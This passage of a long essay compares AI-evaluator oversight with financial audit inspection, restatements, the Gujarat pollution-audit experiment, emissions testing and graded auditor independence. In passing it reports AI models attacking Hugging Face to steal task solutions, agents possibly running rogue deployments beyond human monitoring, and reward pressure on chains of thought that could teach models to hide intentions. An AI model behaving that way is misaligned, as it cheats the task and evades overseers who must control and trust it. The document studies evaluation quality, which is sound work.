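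The method cannot settle the dispute over 2025. It can estimate ratios, for example that inspectors catch about four times as many deficiencies at firms with bad records. But it cannot estimate the actual rates of deficiency and detection, because doubling every detection rate and halving every chance of a deficiency would leave the reported findings the same. So it could not tell whether 40% of audits were deficient and inspectors caught a fifth of them, or about 12% were deficient and inspectors caught 65% of them. The model also assumes that inspection policy stays the same throughout the period studied, and Liu and Matsuno would split their data if it changed substantially. Its basic version counts a firm as having a bad record if it had even one deficiency, so all four of the largest firms would count, since each had several in 2025.

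Discussion slides from the PCAOB describe a shift from inspections centred on individual audits to testing each firm's system of quality control. If the regulator adopts the plan, later deficiency rates may not measure the same thing as earlier ones, which would make years even harder to compare.

### Whether inspections improve audits

Inspections can improve audits even if the published rate is a poor measure of audit quality. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* (Hanlon and Shroff, 2022) concludes that most of the evidence points to better audits after public inspection began. Liu and Matsuno summarise several of the main studies. In 2011 Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that inspections led lower-quality auditors to leave the market, which raises average quality even if the remaining auditors don't improve. Their 2017 study found that inspections also give firms a reason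 to correct deficiencies in their audits of clients' internal controls.

Aobdia's 2018 study of inspections of individual audits found that both accounting firms and their clients changed their behaviour in response, often in line with the standards that inspectors apply in Part I. When firms responded to the private criticisms in Part II, they aimed to improve their clients' financial reporting. This is better evidence than a falling deficiency rate, because it includes changes by clients. But a firm that learns what inspectors look for may improve its paperwork faster than its audits. The accounting site Going Concern joked that the Big Four were back on track in the sense of following "the PCAOB’s checklist of checklists", in *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*.

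Investors seem to value the oversight. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied its effect using differences in when inspections started for different auditors and companies. Share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news once the new oversight applied, which suggests that investors trusted the accounts more but does not prove that the accounts deserved more trust. Companies seem to have made little use of the inspection results, since other research cited by Liu and Matsuno found no significant effect on the market shares of the US audit firms that stayed in business.

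In Liu and Matsuno's simulations, focusing inspections on firms with bad records produced slightly more effort and slightly fewer deficiencies than treating all firms alike, with a little less inspection overall. This happened because a firm with a clean record works harder to keep it. However, the simulation used invented numbers. A regulator that inspected this way would also make its deficiency rates harder to compare, because it would examine some firms much more closely than others.

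### Two reviews of the same companies in New York

The inspectors' own detection rate is still unknown. A second team can estimate it by inspecting the same cases again, and something close to this has happened with AI audits in New York City. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, to publish the results, and to tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it picks 30% of women and 50% of men, for example, women have an impact ratio of 0.6. A ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination.

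The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed its enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. In the same 32 companies, the department found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance (AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*). If all 17 were real, the department had caught about 6% of them.

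That figure is rough, because the Comptroller called the problems potential and one company may have had several, but a few doubtful cases could not explain so large a difference. Anyone who saw only the department's result would have thought that nearly all the companies obeyed the law. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

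According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post a bias audit. An inspector who starts from published audits will not find employers that skipped the audit. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

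The case is only partly comparable to an inspection of AI evaluators, because both reviewers were checking whether employers had complied with the law and did not set out to measure how well the bias auditors had done their calculations. But it is an example of an inspector of AI audits reporting a low count of problems that reflected the inspector's work more than the companies' compliance.

### What an inspector of AI evaluations would examine

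The file of an AI evaluation would differ from an accountant's working papers, and its most important contents would be the test transcripts. An inspector could mark a random sample by hand and compare the marks with the evaluator's. The inspector might find that the model wrote that it was probably being tested, or that it failed some tasks because a tool crashed, in which case those failures are not evidence of what it can do.

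Scoring code is easier to check than most accounting evidence because an inspector can run it. Running τ-bench's scoring code on correct, wrong and empty replies would have exposed its scoring error. The inspector could also rerun part of the evaluation if the developer has kept that version of the model and grants access to it, whereas an inspector of a financial audit cannot go back and count the stock a company held at the time.

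Discarded runs matter because a finished report looks the same whether or not the evaluator had a good reason to drop them. Suppose an evaluator tries six ways of prompting a model to plan a dangerous experiment. Five give success rates between 12% and 16%, and the sixth gives 41%. The evaluator decides that a scoring bug caused the sixth result, drops it and reports a rate of about 14%. The report is right if there was a bug, but otherwise it leaves out the most important result. The inspector can find out whether there was a bug by looking at the sixth set of transcripts.

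An inspector could see how the conclusions changed by comparing the published report with the draft the evaluator wrote before receiving the developer's comments. If "substantial help to an amateur" became "limited help", the inspector should ask what new evidence justified the change. A factual correction from the developer might justify it, but a complaint about tone would not. Readers cannot make this comparison themselves because they never see the draft, even when the evaluator is allowed to mention redactions.

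An AI equivalent of a Part I.A finding would mean that the evaluator lacked enough evidence for its conclusion. The hurried evaluator in the water treatment example would deserve such a finding even if the model later proved harmless. But the inspector would need a standard for how much evidence is enough. AEF-1 leaves that to the evaluator's judgement, and without a more definite standard, inspectors and evaluators would often disagree about findings.

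Inspections would also require evaluators to keep their records. US law allows the PCAOB to make accounting firms retain documents for inspection (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7214*). An AI evaluator's contract would similarly have to require it to keep transcripts, code and drafts, and allow the inspector to see the developer's confidential material.

An overall deficiency rate would be of little use in AI for now, because there are too few evaluations. If an inspector examined 20 evaluations in a year and found three deficient, the rate would be 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Publishing a description of each finding would help readers more. With so few evaluations, the inspector could examine all the important ones, which would remove the problem of selection.

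The dispute over the 2025 results also suggests that an inspecting body should publish how many findings its staff proposed, how many it dropped after the evaluator objected and how many it dropped after anyone else intervened. These counts would reveal no trade secrets. If the PCAOB had published them, the public would know whether the Big Four's rate fell before or after the firms saw their drafts.

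### Who could inspect AI evaluators

No organisation has the job of inspecting the files of AI evaluators in general. Government institutes such as CAISI and the AI Security Institute have the technical skill to do it, but they run evaluations themselves, so they would be judging work much like their own. They also depend on developers' cooperation for access.

Accounting firms that sell formal examinations of a client's controls already undergo a form of inspection. The AICPA requires them to have another accounting firm review a sample of that work every three years. These reviews can cover accounting firms' reports on AI controls, but not the work of the non-profits that test the models. Members of the AI Evaluator Forum could review one another's evaluations in the same way. They have the expertise, but there are few of them and they often work with the same developers. Congress abandoned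 peer review for auditors of public companies after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

The board committees that developers are setting up under the White House accord could act sooner than any new regulator. A committee could require every outside evaluator to keep a complete file and pay a second evaluator to inspect it. The second evaluator would still be working for the developer, so this would be better at catching careless work than work that was too favourable to the developer.

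Several proposals would create an outside body. In 2022 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation, and suggested a national board to oversee the auditors of AI. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, would in its original form have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and withdraw that approval. The attorney general would have supervised them mainly through their plans and annual reports, rather than by reading the transcripts of particular evaluations. Brundage and colleagues would require accredited evaluators for their higher assurance levels, but accreditation mostly establishes whether an organisation is fit to do the work, so an inspection would still be needed to establish whether it did a particular piece of work properly.

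Any such body would need funding that does not depend on the firms it inspects, and the power to demand their files. The PCAOB has both by law. Fees from public companies provide most of its budget, and an accounting firm cannot audit those companies without submitting to inspection. A voluntary body could inspect only the evaluators that agreed, and careless ones would have good reason to decline.

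## Failures that come to light later

Inspectors judge how an auditor did the work, but investors care more about whether the accounts were right. Sometimes a company later restates its accounts, which shows that the auditor's clean opinion was wrong, even if the audit file looked sound. Restatements also predicted allegations against auditors better than any other measure that Rajgopal and colleagues tested. An AI evaluator could likewise be judged by the problems it missed that were discovered later.

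### Many deficiencies, few restatements

The accounting industry likes this measure because it makes auditors look good. Teitelbaum (2024), in *Do PCAOB Inspection Deficiencies Signal a Firm’s Audit Quality?*, gives the Center for Audit Quality's count for the US firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. From 2009 to 2022, inspectors found 1,451 of 4,668 audits (31%) deficient. Only 37 audits (0.8%) led to a "Big R" restatement, the serious kind in which a company must announce that its earlier accounts are unreliable. For 2025, the Center reports one restatement from 312 inspected audits.

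Teitelbaum concludes that inspections confirm the auditors' opinions 99% of the time. "Confirm" is too strong, because inspectors can miss errors outside the areas they select. But the inspected audits are riskier than most, so errors may be rarer among audits in general.

Doxey and colleagues avoided the selection problem by counting Big R restatements across most US public companies. About 8.5% of the audited accounts for 2005 later needed one. The share fell below 5% by 2007 and has been 1% to 2% in recent years. Auditors often accept a 5% risk of missing a material error, so by that rule of thumb they are doing well. Investors' losses also look small. Falls in share prices around the announcements cost them about 0.025% of the market's value a year. Doxey and colleagues suggest that regulators and academics may be putting too much effort into improving audits. One of them holds a professorship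 funded by Ernst & Young, but anyone with the same commercial databases can repeat the count.

### Errors that nobody finds

Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, called this view of audit quality "too simplistic". In *Our Collective Work to Protect Investors*, Williams (2024) objects that companies don't restate errors they never discover, and that the accounts may be right despite a poor audit because the company's own staff got them right.

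The second objection is that, even if every error eventually surfaces, the error rate in audited accounts doesn't show what share of errors the auditors caught. If 2% of audited accounts turn out to be wrong, perhaps 5% of companies had made a material error and the auditors caught 60% of them, or perhaps 2% had made one and the auditors caught none. Doxey and colleagues consider the extreme case of an auditor that approves everything unexamined. They reply that the auditor's record would reveal this over time, which is true if the record is long enough and the errors become public.

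The number of errors that stay hidden is very hard to estimate. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment. Andersen's former clients had to hire new auditors, and journalists and investors were suddenly looking for the next Enron among them. The paper compared how often misconduct that had started before the end of November 2001 came to light at these companies and at others. If, for example, it surfaced at 9% of the former Andersen clients and 3% of other companies, and both groups had misbehaved equally often, then normal scrutiny exposes at most a third of it, because even the extra scrutiny must have missed some cases. For restatements, excluding clerical errors, the paper estimated that normal scrutiny exposes 34%.

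If only a third of serious errors come to light today, the recent rate of 1% to 2% becomes 3% to 6%, which is no longer comfortably below the benchmark. Doxey and colleagues respond that the Andersen estimate may not apply outside its period, and that even double the known rate would be under 5% in most years. They also cite a survey in which no executive admitted to financial fraud when asked directly, while an indirect method produced an estimate of 12.4% over five years. The margin of error on that estimate ran from about 1% to 24%, which is too wide to settle the matter.

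Restatement counts and inspection deficiency rates have also moved in opposite directions. In 2024 Christina Ho, a PCAOB board member, defended the state of auditing by noting that restatements of all kinds had fallen from 858 in 2013 to 402 in 2022, according to Soyoung Ho's *PCAOB Chair Williams Criticizes Restatements as Indicator of Audit Quality* (2024). Deficiency rates had been rising for several years by then. That December, PCAOB Chair Williams said in remarks published by the PCAOB that the largest firms' deficiency rates were improving and that restatements were increasing.

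A rise in restatements can be a good sign. Williams points out that restatements tend to accompany a change of audit firm, and the new auditor may have found its predecessor's mistake. Measures of audit quality should therefore count a restatement against the firm that approved the original accounts.

### How long a record has to be

Suppose one AI model in ten has a serious flaw. An evaluator that catches and reports 90% of these flaws will clear a flawed model in 1% of its engagements, and one that catches and reports 70% will do so in 3%. Suppose also that every such failure becomes public. The table shows a possible record for each evaluator after 50 engagements.

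| Failures in 50 engagements | Evaluator with a 1% failure rate | Evaluator with a 3% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 22% |
| One | 31% | 34% |
| Two or more | 9% | 44% |

A clean record is mild evidence that an evaluator is good. If better and worse evaluators were equally common, one with no failures would have a 73% chance of being the better kind. Both kinds have about a one in three chance of exactly one failure, so a single failure is almost worthless as evidence, even though it would make the news.

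Telling a better evaluator from a worse one with reasonable confidence takes about 260 engagements. A regulator could then flag any evaluator with six or more failures, which would catch 79% of the worse evaluators and wrongly flag about 5% of the better ones. At ten engagements a year, reaching 260 would take 26 years, by which time the evaluator would have different staff and be testing very different models.

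In practice some failures would stay hidden. If a third of them surfaced, the chance of a clean record over 50 engagements would rise to 85% for the better evaluator and 61% for the worse one. The record also depends on how risky the clients are. If 30% of its clients' models were flawed, the better evaluator would have the same 3% failure rate as the worse one.

Buyers may overestimate how much they can learn from an auditor's short record. Doxey and colleagues asked 17 audit committee members to choose between hypothetical auditors who had given ten, nine or six correct opinions in their last ten. When the members had to weigh accuracy against one other quality, they preferred the more accurate auditor in 28 of 34 choices. But a real auditor with a 1% failure rate would have a 90% chance of a perfect record over ten audits, and one with a 3% failure rate would have a 74% chance, so most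 of these auditors would have identical records.

Restatements work better in research because academics can pool thousands of audits and compare groups of auditors. AI evaluators could eventually do the same, for example to test whether evaluations with access to a model's weights miss fewer flaws. They would need a shared definition of a missed flaw.

### What would count as a restatement in AI

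The nearest equivalent is when someone finds an ability after release that the evaluation had ruled out. To count against the evaluator, the ability should be found in the same version of the model, using no more skill or computing power than the evaluation claimed to cover. SecureBio's retest of o3 in virology, described earlier, comes close, but OpenAI had run the first test itself. Other candidates are an incident within the scope of the evaluation and a correction to a published result.

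In March 2026, METR corrected its estimates of models' time horizons, one of its best-known measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the formula for estimating it included an unnecessary penalty term, which inflated the estimates for the strongest models. Removing the term cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. METR could reasonably have been expected to catch the mistake earlier, since it was in METR's own analysis. But the correction was much smaller than the uncertainty METR had already reported, which was often a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, which would also have been a reasonable choice, lowers the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about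 12 hours to about 7. A tally of corrections would therefore need to count only material ones, such as those that change a report's conclusion.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is harder to classify. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI's models attacked the site to steal the solutions to tasks they were supposed to solve, and OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible. METR had assessed OpenAI and three other developers that February and March. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially in the following months.

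Counting incidents would unfairly penalize METR, which had examined the company four months earlier. METR had assessed an earlier period and had warned of roughly this kind of event, and nobody could expect it to foresee the particular attack. But its wording would have been hard to prove wrong, because "plausibly" would also have been consistent with no incident.

Blaming an evaluator for missing something requires knowing how the failure happened. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An investigation of one week in July is unlikely to show whether evaluators could have found warning signs in March. It would also be awkward for METR to judge that question, because it did one of the evaluations itself.

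After METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error in training had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function that scores the model. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists Opus 4.6 among the models affected. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to keep bad intentions out of it, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence of what the model intends. An outside reviewer could hardly have found the error without examining the training code or logs. The disclosure is a good reason to recheck any of METR's conclusions that relied on the model's reasoning, though it does not show that they were wrong.

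Another review shows how a weak argument can lead to a correct conclusion. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a survey with too small a sample and had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It eventually agreed, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. Anyone scoring Anthropic's assessment by its outcome would have given it full marks despite the weak evidence, which is the problem Williams's second objection describes.

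Outsiders also need a complete list of an evaluator's engagements to work out its failure rate, and they cannot get one if developers can quietly withdraw from unfavourable evaluations. In METR's assessment of the four developers, any company could have withdrawn without the public being told.

### Forecasts that can be scored

Evaluators could make their conclusions easier to check by stating probabilities in advance. METR came close in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where it tried to set an upper limit on the capabilities OpenAI might reach over the next six months, which can be checked once that period ends. METR's Ajeya Cotra has done the same with personal forecasts, predicting in January 2026 how good AI would become at software engineering that year. With ten months still to go, Cotra judged the predictions much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*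 (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Suppose three evaluators each examine the same ten models and state, for each one, the chance that a second team testing the same version a year later will find a serious flaw. The second team finds a serious flaw in one of the ten.

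| Evaluator | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| C | 60% for two models, including the flawed one, and 5% for the other eight | 0.054 |
| D | 10% for every model | 0.090 |
| E | 0% for every model | 0.100 |

C's squared errors are 0.16 for the flawed model, 0.36 for the false alarm and 0.0025 for each of the other models, for a total of 0.54. D knew how common flaws are but could not tell which model had one. E cleared every model and ranks last, although counting correct verdicts would have tied E with C.

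However, scoring does not solve the problem of rare failures. Suppose 3% of models have serious failures, and one evaluator always forecasts 3% while an overconfident one always forecasts 1%. Over 50 models, the accurate evaluator scores better only if at least two models fail, which has a 44% chance of happening. If one fails, the evaluators tie, and if none fail, the overconfident evaluator scores better.

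It would be better to score evaluators mostly on questions whose answers are less predictable and arrive sooner. An evaluator could forecast whether a tenfold larger computing budget would lift the model's success rate above 50%, or whether someone will publish, within 90 days, a prompt that gets past the model's refusals. One evaluation could include dozens of these questions, so a useful record might build up within a year or two. An evaluator that answers these questions well could still be bad at judging rare disasters, but one that is consistently overconfident on these questions deserves less trust on everything else.

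The forecasts should apply to the exact version tested. Otherwise, a developer who fixes a flaw because of the evaluator's warning would make the warning look mistaken. Somebody also has to look for the flaw, because a flaw that nobody looks for will be scored as if it did not exist. The second team in the example does this, and without that team C would have had the worst score of the three.

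## Independence and accreditation of the evaluator

An evaluator's record of failures takes years to build, so anyone choosing an evaluator today is more likely to look at its independence and accreditation. An evaluator is independent if nobody with a stake in the result can influence what it tests or reports. It is accredited if an outside body has formally recognised it as competent. Independence mainly affects the reporting rate, because an evaluator that depends on the developer has a reason to withhold its findings. Accreditation is supposed to indicate a good detection rate, but the accrediting body has usually checked the evaluator's qualifications and procedures, not how many flaws it catches.

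An evaluator can be independent without being competent, and vice versa. A university lab with its own funding might be independent but bad at bringing out a model's abilities, while an accredited firm might earn half its income from one developer. Adan and colleagues make a similar distinction. They define independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence, whether from the developer or the computing infrastructure provider. They treat the ability to run and repeat tests as a separate condition, because an evaluator with excellent technical resources may still be restricted in what it can publish.

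### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on independence comes from factories in India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year field experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

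The regulator certified every audit team and reviewed the certificate every two years. Team members needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report. Despite these apparently strict rules, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000.

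The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers put a randomly chosen half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
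- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old rules. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) in chimney gases, but the colleges found 59% over it. A suspiciously large share of the auditors' readings, 73%, fell just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have made up figures that would pass without attracting attention.

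The next table covers all the pollutants and shows what share of violations the auditors reported, based on the paper's estimates. The calculation assumes that the reported violations were real.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the surprise checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

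The last row is a rough measure of audit quality, since it combines detection and reporting. The new rules more than doubled that measure and cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so a difference in competence cannot explain the result. A lack of independence can affect detection as well as reporting. An auditor who has agreed in advance to pass a plant has no reason to pay for laboratory tests, which can lower the detection rate.

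About six months after the last audits, the new rules had reduced average pollution at the plants by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations, since only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest audit. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding a limit, but did so in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

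### Applying the Gujarat rules to AI

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, though two results offer hints. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, presumably because they realised that someone might check those readings too. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors could take higher pay without becoming more accurate if nobody checked their work, and checks would achieve less if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor.

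A similar scheme for AI would need a neutral body to assign evaluators to developers and pay them from a common fund. It would be harder to run than the one in Gujarat. Auditors there measured pollutants by standard procedures, so a second reading could be compared directly with the first, whereas two AI evaluators may define a dangerous ability differently. An AI evaluator may also need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know the client takes a lot of effort. And because the White House accord is voluntary, a bad report may harm a developer much less than a power cut harms a factory, so more honest reports might change developers' behaviour very little.

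Regulators could look for a similar cluster of results just under the limit in AI evaluations. Some developers' safety policies require stronger safeguards once a model's test score passes a certain level. If evaluators kept reporting scores slightly below that level, a regulator would have a reason to look more closely. This check would need scores from many models, and it would not work for evaluations that end in a verbal judgement.

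### Clients who can go elsewhere

When clients can choose their tester, a tester can lose business by failing them, as research on vehicle emissions testing shows. New York State licenses private garages and other businesses to run these tests, and fixes the price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 licensed stations from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, which matters to a garage that also earns money from repairs.

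Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise in a station's pass rate of just under 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 93%. That is enough to pass roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise fail. Bennett and colleagues found several signs that the cause was leniency:

- Competitors nearby made no such difference at stations that test only their own fleets, such as those of city governments and utilities, which have no customers to lose.
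- The effect appeared among cars from before 2001, whose tests are easier to manipulate, and almost disappeared among newer ones.
- Stations in their first year, which needed to win customers, responded about four times as strongly as established ones.

The effect in Chile was much larger. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) used over 15 million inspections of older vehicles to study what happened when the government let a new competitor into a local market. The pass rate for combined emissions and safety inspections rose by nearly 10 percentage points at existing stations. Their pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so they failed about half as many cars as before. The effect was strongest where there had previously been only one station.

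Barahona and colleagues think the effect in New York was small because most stations there already had many competitors. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which also has many competing stations, they found almost no effect, even though other evidence suggested cheating there. In the markets that gained a competitor, pass rates started rising at least two quarters before the new station opened, apparently because the existing stations were building a reputation for easy passes. They recommend giving each area a single station, or assigning drivers to stations and making it harder to switch.

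The White House accord will probably draw new evaluators into a small market. A new firm with no reputation and few clients has much the same reason to be lenient as a new garage that tests car emissions, because its customers can go elsewhere. But an AI developer has more reason than a driver to want a correct answer, since a dangerous model can ruin the developer's reputation, while a driver loses little by keeping a dirty car on the road. The pressure for leniency is probably greatest when a flaw would delay a release but would mostly harm people other than the developer. It would therefore be useful to know how often developers change evaluators after a critical report.

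### Who pays, and who has been before

Companies that buy goods from factories around the world often have auditors check them against a code of conduct. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, summarise research that they first published in 2016 on nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when:

- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer;
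- the audit team had been to that supplier before;
- the team had less experience or less training;
- everyone on the team was a man.

Payment and repeat visits mainly concern auditors' independence, while experience and training concern their competence, so both independence and competence seem to affect what auditors report. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), an earlier account of the same research from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, interprets the result on repeat visits as support for rotating auditors.

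The number of violations an auditor reports, however, depends on how many exist as well as how many the auditor detects. A factory may have fewer violations on the second visit because it fixed the ones found on the first, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from those that don't. Gujarat's experience also suggests that rotating auditors is not enough. The old rules already limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant, but the plant then chose the next one.

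### Grading independence

Rules and professional codes usually treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading it from 0 to 3 on three separate scales. The proposal covers audits of AI agents, including those in which another AI system does some of the checking.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | AI components that auditor and system share | Who could have altered the evidence |
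|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review their own work | Same model, instructions, safety filters, tools and hosting | The system itself, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different version of the model, but shared tools, filters or hosting | The operator or provider, who controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the developer hires and pays | Different model family, supplier and tools; perhaps the same cloud service | Nobody after the event, because an outside witness would show any change; the provider could still have faked the record at the start |
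| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access | No shared AI components, and a separate route to the data | Almost nobody, because secure hardware or cryptography shows how the record arose |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because someone who wants an undeserved clean report only has to defeat the weakest safeguard. Suppose a regulator appoints and pays an auditor, who then uses the developer's own model to check the agent's account of its own behaviour. The auditor gets a 3 for control, but the audit gets a 0 overall because it relies on the developer's model.

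On the first scale, auditors in Gujarat moved from grade 2 under the old rules to grade 3 under the new ones. Their reports improved greatly, which suggests that the difference between the grades can be important, although the new rules also added checks and pay for accuracy. Some AI evaluators fall between these two grades. METR, for example, says it takes no money from the leading developers, but no third party appoints it or guarantees its access.

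The evidence scale measures whether anyone could have altered a record, not whether the record is complete. A developer could keep perfectly secure logs for half its models and keep none for the rest. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to state separately what each important record covers and what it leaves out. They also cap the grade for shared components at 1 if either side does not disclose what it uses.

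### How much extra evaluators add

Shared components matter because evaluators that make the same mistakes add little to each other's work. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey sampling to estimate how many independent auditors a group is worth:

effective number of auditors = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of auditors, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one auditor's misses are unrelated to another's, and 1 if they always miss the same flaws. The average result from a correlated group varies more than the average from an independent group of the same size, and the formula gives the number of independent auditors whose average would vary equally. Five auditors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.67, independent auditors.

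| Actual auditors | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.67 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 6.90 | 1.90 | 1.10 |

The effective number of auditors never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between auditors, no matter how many there are. If ρ is 0.5, a thousand auditors are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

The chance that every evaluator misses a flaw has to be calculated separately from the effective number. If two evaluators each miss a share p of the flaws, and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss a given flaw is p² + ρp(1 − p). If each misses 30% of the flaws and their misses are independent, both miss 9%. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss 19.5%, so the second evaluator catches about a third of the flaws the first one missed, compared with 70% if their misses were independent.

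High correlations are realistic for AI systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Using models from different suppliers evidently does not eliminate high correlation. Those judges were scoring text, though, and their correlation might differ in an audit.

People make correlated mistakes too. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson studied 27 versions of a program that programmers had written independently to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Human evaluators who share no AI components may also miss the same difficult flaws, especially if they use the same benchmarks, so a developer that hires three of them may learn little more than it would from one.

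### Results that rest on assumed values

Ghanem and Al-Bander also use a model to calculate how many faults different kinds of audit would catch and report. They chose the model's values themselves, and no experiment has measured the resulting figures. The table separates the mathematics from the assumptions.

| Result | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Five auditors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.67 | Mathematics, once the correlation is known |
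| An internal audit that uses an AI agent from the same model family catches and reports 5.9% of the faults it could see | Assumptions that 90% of the agent's misses are shared with the system it checks, and that the internal team reports 60% of what it finds |
| The same audit catches none of the faults in half the categories | An assumption about which records an auditor needs to detect each kind of fault |
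| In the worst case, an internal team with separate AI components and secure evidence catches and reports 51.6% of faults, while an outside firm using the developer's model family manages 8.9% | Assumed values for shared misses and for reporting |
| Taking the lowest grade overstates an audit's reliability less often than averaging the grades (27% of combinations against 92%) | The same model and assumed values |

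When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the model's two main assumptions, the 5.9% figure ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. They warn readers not to treat such figures as expected detection rates. The model leaves out false alarms and anything that human auditors find for themselves.

The model assumes that an outside firm that the client hires and pays will report 90% of the faults it catches, which seems high for a market with little oversight. In Gujarat, auditors whom the plants hired and paid reported only about 35% of violations. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because part of that shortfall came from auditors who never took the measurements.

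Combinations with the same overall grade can also differ widely. Among those with an overall grade of 1, the worst-case share of faults caught and reported ranges from zero to 51.6%. Readers would need to see all three grades, and the paper recommends publishing them.

### What current rules ask of evaluators

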